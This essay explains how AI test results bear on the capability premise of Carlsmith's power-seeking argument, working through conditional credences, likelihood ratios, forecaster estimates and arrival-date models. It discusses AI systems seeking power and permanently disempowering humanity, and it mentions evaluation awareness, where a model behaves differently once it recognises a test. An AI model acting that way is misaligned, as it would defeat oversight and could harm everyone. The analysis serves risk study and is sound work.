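# Converting autonomy and situational-awareness test results into probabilities for the capability premise of power-seeking AI arguments

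## The capability premise and the tests that bear on it

Power-seeking arguments are a family of arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In outline, an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend would find money, computing resources and influence useful for almost any of those goals. It might try to acquire them and, if capable enough, leave humans permanently unable to regain control. These arguments depend on a capability premise, the claim that by some date people will be able to build systems capable enough to pose this risk, at a price somebody can pay. Early estimates of the premise's probability came from general forecasts of AI progress. Evaluators now run AI agents through long practical tasks, question models about their own situation and record what the work costs. These results should bear on the premise, but converting a test score into a probability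 takes several steps, most of which can go wrong.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most explicit versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises with a deadline of 2070 and gave each a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation to argue against.

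| By 2070: | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS systems) | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build APS systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
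| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the six premises. He did not claim much precision, and multiplying his low-end and high-end credences in the same way gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to above 10%. In *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, a post about his move to the AI developer Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability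 that AI destroys humanity's future. That figure has no deadline and does not come from the six premises, so it cannot be used in the table as an update.

### Conditional probability

Every credence after the first is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Carlsmith marks this with a vertical bar, so the tag "| (1)" on the second premise means "given premise 1".

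Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her neighbour is at home this evening, and his window is lit on 90% of the evenings when he is. The probability that he is at home with the window lit is then 50% × 90% = 45%. Carlsmith gets from 65% to 5% by five multiplications of the same sort, which are valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which are easier to read, but we could simply multiply their probabilities only if the premises were independent, and they plainly are not.

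Conditional credences are also hard to form. Assigning a probability to premise 5 requires imagining a world in which the first four are true. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly and treat the premises as less connected than they are, and that a general reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% will lower the product with each added premise. As a check, he recast the argument in three premises, assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to the six-premise version.

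Multiplying the credences also limits how much stronger evidence for the capability premise can raise the probability of the conclusion. Raising the first credence from 65% to 95% while holding the others fixed increases the product from 5.1% to 7.5%, and certainty would increase it to 7.9%. The 2022 revision to above 10% can therefore hardly have come from the first premise alone; Carlsmith must also have changed his credences in later premises or in scenarios outside the six. Evidence against the capability premise has no such limit, since a credence near zero would bring the product near zero. However, the later credences depend partly on when the capability arrives. Carlsmith's 40% on premise 3 partly reflects that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and an early arrival would remove most of those years.

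### What counts as an APS system

A system has *advanced capability*, in Carlsmith's sense, if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as the whole comes close to fully automating the tasks.

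This bar is lower than it may sound, since it does not require superintelligence or a machine that can do everything a human can. Carlsmith deliberately set it low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate. Thorstad argues against the third and fourth premises, but he notes that one might also attack the first by doubting that anyone could build, by 2070, systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. The definition does not require systems that powerful, so a successful objection of this kind might leave premise 1 intact and weaken premise 5 instead.

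*Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He counts a system as an agentic planner if it is close enough to this pattern for an observer to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans this way, whatever its internal mechanism. The system need not plan all the time, hold long-term goals or maximise anything.

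Quite modest systems meet this definition. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an agentic planner, and so, as far as Carlsmith understood them, are various self-driving cars, but thermostats and forest fires are not. He left open whether text predictors like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, qualify. They might do something like planning as they produce text, though this may not be evident from the text alone. He ruled out systems that merely write plans. A text predictor that produces an excellent business plan on request fails the condition because it does not use the plan to select actions that promote an objective of its own.

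*Strategic awareness* builds on agentic planning by requiring the planner's models to be broad and well informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system's models let it answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system must also plan with those models.

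AlphaGo fails here because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars also fail, because they seem to combine a limited, map-like model of the route with short-range predictions about traffic, though he said he had not looked into it. A GPT-3-like system with an excellent understanding of power would still fail if it did not use that understanding in its planning. Tests can easily miss this last requirement, because a questionnaire can show that a model has the knowledge without showing whether the model ever uses it to decide what to do.

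The fourth condition in the premise is financial feasibility, the only one of the four without its own subsection in Carlsmith's chapter on timelines.

### What the 65% rested on

Carlsmith spent about a page on the probability of the first premise and listed a few data points. One was a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as an anchor and extrapolates from how machine-learning systems improve with scale. It yielded a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another came from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, where forecasters in April 2021 gave a 54% probability of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040 and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence.

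Carlsmith also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts. The median respondent gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, respondents gave 3% or 10%. The two questions are nearly the same, and he advised against putting much weight on the numbers.

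He said the 65% came mainly from his own subjective forecast, which he did not set out, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he found anything under about 10% "weirdly confident".

The forecasts on this list concern transformative AI, parity with humans, general intelligence and the automation of all tasks, not APS systems. Most of these milestones require more than Carlsmith's definition does, and none mentions strategic awareness. No item on the list is a test of an AI system against any of the four conditions. Cotra's model comes closest because it draws on measured trends in machine learning, but it extrapolates from scale and does not assess whether any particular system can plan or what that system understands about power. The lack of tests was reasonable enough in 2021. Carlsmith thought that the systems of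 the day lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness, or both, so they would mostly have failed such tests.

### How a test result should move the number

If someone assigns the capability premise a probability of 65%, how far a test result should change that probability depends on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the premise is true, divided by its probability if the premise is false.

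A woman sees a light in her neighbour's window and wants to know whether he is at home. She starts from even odds. The window is lit on 90% of evenings when he is at home and, because of a timer, on 30% of evenings when he is out, so the likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 30% = 3. Multiplying her even odds by three gives three to one, or a 75% probability that he is at home. If the timer lit the window on 90% of the evenings when he is out, the ratio would be one, and seeing the light would not change her odds.

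The same rule applies to the premise. A credence of 65% is odds of 65 to 35, or about 1.86 to 1. To take two made-up ratios, a result three times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false would raise the credence from 65% to 85%, while a result 1.2 times as probable would raise it to 69%.

Most disagreement will be over the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an impressive score on programming tasks if the capability premise is false. That probability may be quite high. Someone who in 2021 gave the premise a 35% chance of being false may have pictured systems that by 2070 are superb at writing software but still don't outperform the best humans at strategy or scientific research, or do so only at a ruinous price. On that view, a high programming score is likely whether or not the premise is true, so it is weak evidence for the premise.

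### Three kinds of evidence

*Agentic task suites* are collections of practical, multi-step tasks that an AI agent must complete from start to finish using tools. They bear on advanced capability and agentic planning. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. METR summarizes a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

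Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power is wider than this, and he compares AI with the best humans, whereas METR's human testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. Some newer tasks cover more of his list. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on the capabilities that matter for AI research and described them as getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This is only one task, reported at second hand, but designing a good experiment is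 much closer to the "scientific research" on Carlsmith's list than fixing a program is.

*Situational-awareness tests* examine what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as what kind of system it is or whether a message comes from a user or an evaluator. Recognising a test as a test is called evaluation awareness. It also affects the other kinds of evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it and so distort the results. Situational awareness is not the same as strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list of claims, lists both as preconditions. It defines situational awareness as an AI system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or deployment. "Precondition" seems about right, since a system can hardly work out what would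 happen if it resisted being turned off without some idea that it is the sort of thing people turn off. But it could have that idea and still know little about power, or never use what it knows to plan.

*Cost per task* bears on financial feasibility. The useful measure is cost per success, which is total spending on attempts and checking divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. An agent that is cheap per attempt may be expensive per success if it fails often or if its failures take an expert to spot. Published figures tend to cover spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. Calculating cost per success from these figures would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed correctly and how long people spent checking. The result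 would still cover only the cost of running a system, while the capability premise is about building one. A laboratory might spend tens of billions of dollars training a system that then does each task for very little, so a low cost per success would not show whether anyone could afford the training.

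## Fixing what the premise claims and by when

The wording of the capability premise has to be fixed before any test score can change its probability. Someone who moves the deadline, reads "possible to build" as "built", or compares AI with typical experts instead of the best humans is estimating the probability of a different claim. Other people's estimates for Carlsmith's premises show that these changes can matter as much as a strong test result.

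### The superforecasters' figures

Open Philanthropy contracted the forecasting company Good Judgment for $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Twenty-one of them, ten with AI expertise, answered alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added their judgments. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

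| By 2070, given the premises above | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and financially feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power, with very large effects | 65% | 30% | 25% |
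| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The medians in the last column multiply to about 0.2%, but the bottom figure is 1% because it is the median of the forecasters' overall estimates, which need not equal the product of the medians above it. Some forecasters also gave overall estimates far from the product of their own answers. For example, one person's six answers in 2022 multiply to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%.

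Carlsmith replied that he had moved only somewhat towards the group. The written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions decades away, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people giving lower figures than his. He also thought premise 6 was largely a matter of ethics. He did say the exercise had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. His defence mostly concerns the later premises, since the superforecasters were more confident than he was in the first three.

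The group's median for the capability premise rose by 12.5 points between the two rounds. Discussion may explain the rise, but new people had also joined and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. The group was never close to agreement. Individual answers in 2022 ranged from 5% to 91.5%, and seven of the twenty-one were below 50%.

### How much the wording moved them

Good Judgment also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 1 January 2070, and the 2023 median was 40%, compared with 80% for APS systems. Carlsmith noted that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether that difference justifies so large a gap. In odds, 80% is four to one and 40% is two to three, so changing the question shifted the odds as much as a test result with a likelihood ratio of six would.

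If we assume that any AGI would also be an APS system, and treat the medians as one person's beliefs, they imply that AGI will not exist by 2070 in half of the futures where APS systems have become possible. That could be a sensible view, since an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that confer power. But some of the 40-point gap may also come from futures in which people could build AGI and choose not to, because the APS question is about what will be possible and the AGI question is about what will exist. We can't tell how much from the two medians.

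One forecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet because the separate entries were distorting the median. The average for the capability premise is 91.5%. Since neither answer can exceed 100%, the lower one must have been at least 83%, so the two answers differed by at most 17 points. The difference could have been larger for someone whose answers were nearer 50%.

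A larger panel's answers also varied with the definition. After the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that their median probability by 2070 was 13% for AGI and 3.8% for "transformative AI". The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Its definition of transformative AI required world output to exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15% in a single year.

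However, differences in wording do not explain all the differences between forecasts. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within the next twenty years, while the tournament panel, using nearly the same definition, gave 13% for a much later date. Some gaps between answers to differently worded questions may also be due to inconsistency. In the discussion under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a member of the group took AI researchers' conflicting answers about "human-level" AI and full automation of labour as a sign that they hadn't thought deeply about either. A precise premise would not remove that inconsistency, but it would make it easier to spot.

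### The report's other reviewers

Twelve other people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a probability for the capability premise by 2070. David Wallace gave 10%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 25%, Ben Garfinkel 30% and Christian Tarsney 55%. Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda gave 65%, Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad 75%, Daniel Kokotajlo 77% and Nate Soares 85%. An anonymous software engineer gave 90%. An anonymous computer scientist gave an ambiguous answer that could mean "more than 99%" or "more than 0.99%". The median is 70% if we read that answer as 99% and 65% if we read it as about 1%.

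We should not treat the twelve reviewers as a representative sample. According to the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, and it did not prioritize hearing from machine-learning researchers in particular. We also can't infer much about the reviewers' conclusions from their answers on this premise. Thorstad gave the premise 75% but put the overall probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%, while Wallace gave the premise 10% and put catastrophe at 2%.

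Soares's 85% does not strictly belong on the list because he used his own concept instead of Carlsmith's definition. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he described it as AI that can reason long and deeply enough to develop technologies such as lethal nanotechnology. This requires more capability than Carlsmith's definition, but the other conditions are weaker. Soares did not think strategic awareness mattered much, and he was willing to count a system as carrying out plans even if it only produced designs for humans to build.

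Garfinkel and Carlsmith meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without its search procedure, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. The search lets AlphaGo make better decisions when it has more time. Without it, the program plays whatever its network has already learned, which Garfinkel did not count as planning in a strict sense. Carlsmith requires only that something like a simulation takes place and helps determine the output, and a large network might do this internally. Garfinkel's reading makes the premise harder to satisfy. The versions of the premise at the end of this section use Carlsmith's reading.

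### The deadline

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He says his main arguments do not depend on any particular period, but the probability of the first premise does. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median estimates were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. These forecasts are from October 2022 and are out of date, but they show how much the probability can change with the year alone.

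People who nearly agree about one deadline can also disagree widely about another. For 2070, Kokotajlo gave 77% and Carlsmith gave 65%. For 2030, Kokotajlo gave 50% and took Carlsmith's figure to be 20%, which Carlsmith did not dispute. Kokotajlo's odds are 1.8 times Carlsmith's for 2070 and four times Carlsmith's for 2030. Kokotajlo thought the 2030 gap made little difference to what anyone should do, but Carlsmith thought it might well matter, especially if an early arrival is more dangerous.

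A near deadline also needs an exact date. "By 2070" can mean by the start or the end of that year, and the difference hardly matters over several decades. But in late 2026, the start of 2030 is about three years away and the end is about four. The worked examples use deadlines of 31 December in 2030, 2040 and 2070.

### Possible, built and released

The premise is about what people *could* build. A system must be possible before anyone can build it, and built before anyone can release it. So for any deadline, it is at least as probable that such a system is possible as that one has been built, and at least as probable that one has been built as that one has been released.

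Suppose a laboratory trains a system that meets all four conditions, decides after testing that it is too dangerous, and never releases it. The capability premise is true, because the laboratory has shown that an APS system can be built, even though the claim that someone has released one remains false. A decision not to release a system is therefore no evidence against the premise, and it is evidence for the premise if the laboratory withheld the system because it was too capable.

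Release matters later in the argument, because premise 4 concerns deployed systems. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he expected significant delays between developing a system and deploying it widely, and compared them with the slow adoption of electricity and self-driving cars. If we wrote "released" into the first premise and left the later credences unchanged, we would count those delays twice. Writing "built" would cause a similar problem with premise 2, which already covers whether anyone has a reason to build the systems. Release may also be too late a point to look for danger. A commenter on the *Reviews* post pointed out that programmers run software many times before they deploy it, so an unsafe system could do harm during testing.

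A pause in training works differently, since it can delay when a system becomes possible. Suppose the probability that people will be able to build APS systems is 40% by 2030, 50% by 2032, 79% by 2068 and 80% by 2070. If every developer stopped for two years and learned nothing in the meantime, the whole schedule would slip by two years, so the probability for 2032 would fall from 50% to 40%, but the probability for 2070 would fall only from 80% to 79%. A pause at one company would do less, because its competitors would carry on. A permanent worldwide halt could do far more, because people might never learn how to build such a system.

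Nobody can directly observe whether a system is possible. We usually find out when somebody builds it, which may be some time after it first became possible. To make the claim easier to check, the versions below count a system as possible once at least one organisation has the methods, hardware and money to build it without a further research breakthrough.

### Systems, humans and tasks

Under Carlsmith's definition, many smaller systems can count as one. Requiring a single model would lower the probability for little reason, because a thousand cooperating agents that take over a research programme are as powerful as a single model that does the same. But the same combination has to meet every condition. A superb hacking program and a separate chatbot that understands power form an APS system only if the chatbot's understanding informs the hacking program's plans. The combination must also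 be affordable as a whole.

Replacing "the best humans" with "typical experts" makes the premise more probable and brings it closer to what evaluators measure, since METR compares AI with experienced professionals. But it also weakens the premise's link to the rest of the argument. Carlsmith set his capability condition so that any power-seeking by the systems would be worth taking seriously. Matching an ordinary security engineer may not be enough for that, although thousands of cheap copies might be. The versions below compare AI with people working without AI assistance, because if the humans could use the latest AI, the standard would rise with every new model.

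The probability also depends on how many tasks the premise requires, though this matters less when progress on different tasks is strongly correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that scientific research and persuasion each have a 70% chance of near-full automation by 2040. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability of both is 49% and the probability of at least one is 91%. If neither can happen without the other, both probabilities are 70%. Carlsmith's phrase "some set of tasks" seems to allow a single task, though he warned that the tasks that confer power may change with society and technology. The "listed tasks" in the versions below are his examples: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

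### Three versions of the premise

Carlsmith was looking for a level of capability that is necessary for the danger, and he doubted that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. In a footnote, he says his preferred precise threshold would be machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he does not think the danger requires that much. The strong version below builds on this threshold, and the middle version stays close to his main definition.

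All three versions treat agentic planning and strategic awareness the same way, so any difference between their probabilities comes from the capability and cost they require. A system that meets one version also meets any weaker one, so an estimate that gives a stronger version a higher probability than a weaker one for the same year must be mistaken.

- *Weak version:* By the end of the stated year, at least one organisation can build, at a price it can pay, an AI system that does most of the work involved in at least one listed task as well as a typical experienced professional, and that plans agentically with strategic awareness.
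- *Middle version:* By the end of the stated year, at least one organisation can build, at a price it can pay, an AI system that almost fully automates at least one listed task at or above the level of the best humans, and that plans agentically with strategic awareness.
- *Strong version:* By the end of the stated year, at least one organisation can build, at a price it can pay, an AI system that almost fully automates every listed task at or above the level of the best humans, does roughly any other task better and more cheaply than human workers, and plans agentically with strategic awareness.

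## Whether test results change the probability or only the date

Each version of the capability premise has a deadline, so its probability depends on how likely APS systems are to ever become possible and affordable, and on when that is expected to happen. A test result can change either estimate. If it changes only the expected date, it can greatly change the forecast for 2030 while barely changing the forecast for 2070.

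The dated probability, F(T), is the probability that APS systems have become possible and affordable by the end of year T. It equals p × G(T), where p is the eventual probability, that this ever happens, and G(T) is the arrival distribution, the probability that it happens by the end of year T if it happens at all. Someone who puts p at 85%, and thinks that APS systems have a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2046 if they ever arrive, has a dated probability for 2046 of 85% × 50% = 42.5%. For later years, G(T) rises towards 100%, so F(T) rises towards p but never exceeds it.

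The remaining 15% covers every way the systems might never arrive. Carlsmith expects humans to become able to build agents that rival or exceed their own abilities, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". The 15% would include those three exceptions and the possibility that the problem is too hard or too expensive.

### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative. In this example, p is 85%, and the waiting time from the end of 2026 follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative and may be very large. The distribution's spread, sigma, is 0.9 throughout. With a median of 20 years, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 8 and 49 years.

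G for a deadline is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below ln(years remaining ÷ median) ÷ sigma, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the end of 2030 and a median of 20 years, ln(4 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.9 = −1.79, and about 3.7% of the curve lies below that point. Multiplying by 0.85 gives a dated probability of 3.1%.

| Median wait, if APS systems ever arrive | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2070 |
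|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3% | 29% | 69% |
| 10 years | 13% | 55% | 81% |
| 5 years | 34% | 74% | 84% |

With a 20-year median, the probability for 2070 is close to Carlsmith's 65%. Cutting the median to five years multiplies the 2030 probability by 11 but the 2070 probability by only 1.2. Even with the 20-year median, most of the probability of arrival falls before 2070, so shortening the median adds little to the 2070 probability, and no change in the median could raise it above 85%.

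The same cut multiplies the odds of the 2030 premise by 16 and the odds of the 2070 premise by 2.4, so we can't say how strongly a test result supports the capability premise until we name a deadline.

A change in p changes the probability for every deadline by the same proportion. If the median stays at ten years and p falls from 85% to 60%, the three figures fall to 9%, 39% and 57%, each about 29% lower. Most results from agentic task suites, including measured doubling times, are evidence about how soon systems will reach a given level, so they mainly change G.

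The example's spread may be too narrow. *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, recommends spreading one's probability over many possible dates. A commenter on the essay gives 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of superintelligence of 2027 and 2195 for Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2028 and 2165 for Eli Lifland. Superintelligence is a higher bar than Carlsmith's, but the long tails matter here because a 10% chance of arrival after 2195 limits the 2070 forecast exactly as a 10% chance of "never" would.

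### Telling "never" from "later"

Medical statisticians use the same equation when some patients relapse after treatment and others never will. Their *mixture cure model* separates the share of patients who will relapse from the timing of their relapses. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) explains that a short study cannot yield that share because a patient who will never relapse looks the same as one who will relapse after the study ends. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) calls such cases "observationally indistinguishable". To estimate the share, follow-up must cover the whole range of possible relapse times, a formal condition that *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits to the statisticians Maller and Zhou.

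AI forecasters have less evidence than clinical researchers, who can follow hundreds of patients in a trial. There is only one history of AI to study, and the capability has not yet arrived unless some existing system already qualifies. A lognormal distribution also has no last possible date, so strictly speaking, no wait would be long enough to rule out a later arrival.

Suppose Ruth uses the example above with a 20-year median. Sam puts p, the probability that APS systems ever arrive, at 45%, but he expects them sooner if they do arrive, with a median of 12 years and a sigma of 0.73. Both give a 3% probability of arrival by 2030 and 16% by 2035. Ruth gives 29% by 2040 and 69% by 2070, while Sam gives 26% and 43%. Waiting until 2035 to see whether anyone can build an APS system would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement. They would need evidence about what makes AI systems improve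 and what could stop that improvement.

### Evidence that would change the eventual probability

If a laboratory builds a system that meets all four conditions, p and the dated probabilities for that year and every later year become 100%. Building it also shows that the system is affordable, at least in the sense of the three versions above, because the laboratory has paid for it.

Demonstrating a single condition has a smaller effect. Suppose 5 of the 15 percentage points assigned to "never" come from the worry that nobody will learn how to train reliable agentic planning. A system that plans reliably would remove those 5 points, and p would rise from 85% to 85 ÷ 95, or 89%. Somebody would still have to combine planning with the other conditions in one system.

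Evidence on the other side could come from performance that stops improving even with more computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect the most informative results from training runs costing $10 billion or more. (Language models drafted most of that report for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed and checked the work.) They think the case that current designs are insufficient would grow stronger if performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems, causal inference and long multistep tasks stayed flat or brittle despite a massive increase in computing power.

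Flat scores alone would not be enough to lower the probability. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, many leading models score in the high 80s out of 100, near the level of human experts, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them. A real plateau might also be temporary. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. If that caused a plateau, artificially generated training data might end it.

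Predictions of a plateau can also rest on poor measurements. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) recalls an argument from roughly 2018 to 2021 that progress would soon stall unless AGI came first. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. The commenter now thinks the true doubling time was between 6 and 10 months, in which case training runs would have reached that cost much later.

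Even a real plateau would mostly change the date. Sarma and colleagues give an implied timeline of "2050s or later" for people who think deep learning faces fundamental limits, so the capability still arrives, but after a long delay. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that systems built only to predict the next piece of text cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack models of the world and cannot plan. But he expected researchers to switch to a different method, and in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

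Made-up numbers can show how the effect might divide between p and the date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough, a 35% chance that people need a new method and eventually find it, and a 15% chance that nobody ever succeeds. The next large increase in computing power has a 10% chance of producing a plateau if current methods are enough and an 80% chance otherwise. If current methods are enough, APS systems have a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and are certain to arrive by 2070. If people need a new method and find it, the chances are zero by 2030 and 80% by 2070.

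After a plateau, the three possibilities have weights of 50 × 10% = 5, 35 × 80% = 28 and 15 × 80% = 12. "Never" now has 12 of the total weight of 45, or 27%, so p is 73%. The same method gives the other figures.

| | Eventual probability | By end of 2030 | By end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 85% | 12.5% | 78% |
| After a plateau | 73% | 3% | 61% |
| After continued improvement | 95% | 20% | 92% |

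The plateau cuts the 2030 forecast by more than three-quarters but p by only about a seventh. Continued improvement raises p and brings the expected date forward, so good test results are evidence about both. How much p rises depends on how likely a plateau seemed beforehand. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that someone who expects AI to stagnate short of AGI should become more confident in AGI with every year that it doesn't. Another year of progress should barely change the estimate of someone who never thought stagnation likely.

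A proof that nobody can train some required ability would lower p the most. It would have to cover every affordable method, including methods not yet invented, because a limit on today's language models would leave other designs open. For planning and strategic awareness, it would also have to show why a machine could not do what human brains already do. Carlsmith notes that brains work under tight physical constraints, such as neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second. This makes a permanent physical barrier look unlikely, though it does not show that anyone will discover how to build such a system. Some events that would lower p, such as a permanent worldwide ban, are not test results.

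### Why a success counts for more than a failure

The capability premise is a claim that something is possible. One success at what the premise describes can prove it, while a failure shows only that the tested system can't do it. Passing a programming test isn't enough to prove the premise, which requires much more than the ability to pass that test.

A model's failure on a test can go out of date quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in 2020, and several models scored above 86% by 2024. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions, OpenAI's o1 initially scored about 8%, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37%. A forecaster who treated the early failures as a limit could have been badly wrong, although neither test measures APS systems.

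If nobody can build an APS system by the end of 2030, the 2070 forecast should fall only a little. In the lognormal example with a ten-year median, nobody can build one by then in 84% of the futures where such systems become possible by 2070, and in all of the futures where they do not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.84, which lowers the 2070 forecast from 81% to 78% and p from 85% to 83%. Someone who was more confident of an early arrival should revise their forecast more. With a five-year median, the same failure lowers the 2070 forecast from 84% to 76% and p to 77%.

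Such a failure can even raise the forecast for the next few years. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses this counterintuitive feature of unsuccessful searches. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a letter is in her desk, with a 20% chance for each of the four drawers. If she finds three of them empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 50%, but the probability that it is in the last drawer rises from 20% to 50%.

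In the ten-year example, the probability that APS systems arrive between 2027 and 2030 is 13%. If they don't arrive by then, the probability that they arrive in the following four years is 24%. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, become slightly less sure that APS systems will ever arrive and more worried about the next four years.

In 2021, Tom Davidson built a forecasting method around this kind of failure. His report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses only the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020 and three inputs to AI research: time, the number of researchers and computing power. The method estimates the probability that each year fails to produce AGI, given that all earlier years failed, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of no AGI by the deadline. Epoch AI's explainer,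 *Grokking semi-informative priors*, reports a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036. The method ignores how capable AI systems had become, so this figure was a starting point to be revised with other evidence. Still, it shows that a long record of failure need not push a forecast close to zero.

### How far the capability premise can move the conclusion

If Carlsmith's other credences stay fixed, certainty about the capability premise would raise his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, so evidence about this premise can multiply the total by at most 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54. Evidence that only moves the arrival date earlier has a smaller effect. In the lognormal example, cutting the median from 20 years to 5 multiplies the 2070 probability, and therefore the total, by 1.23.

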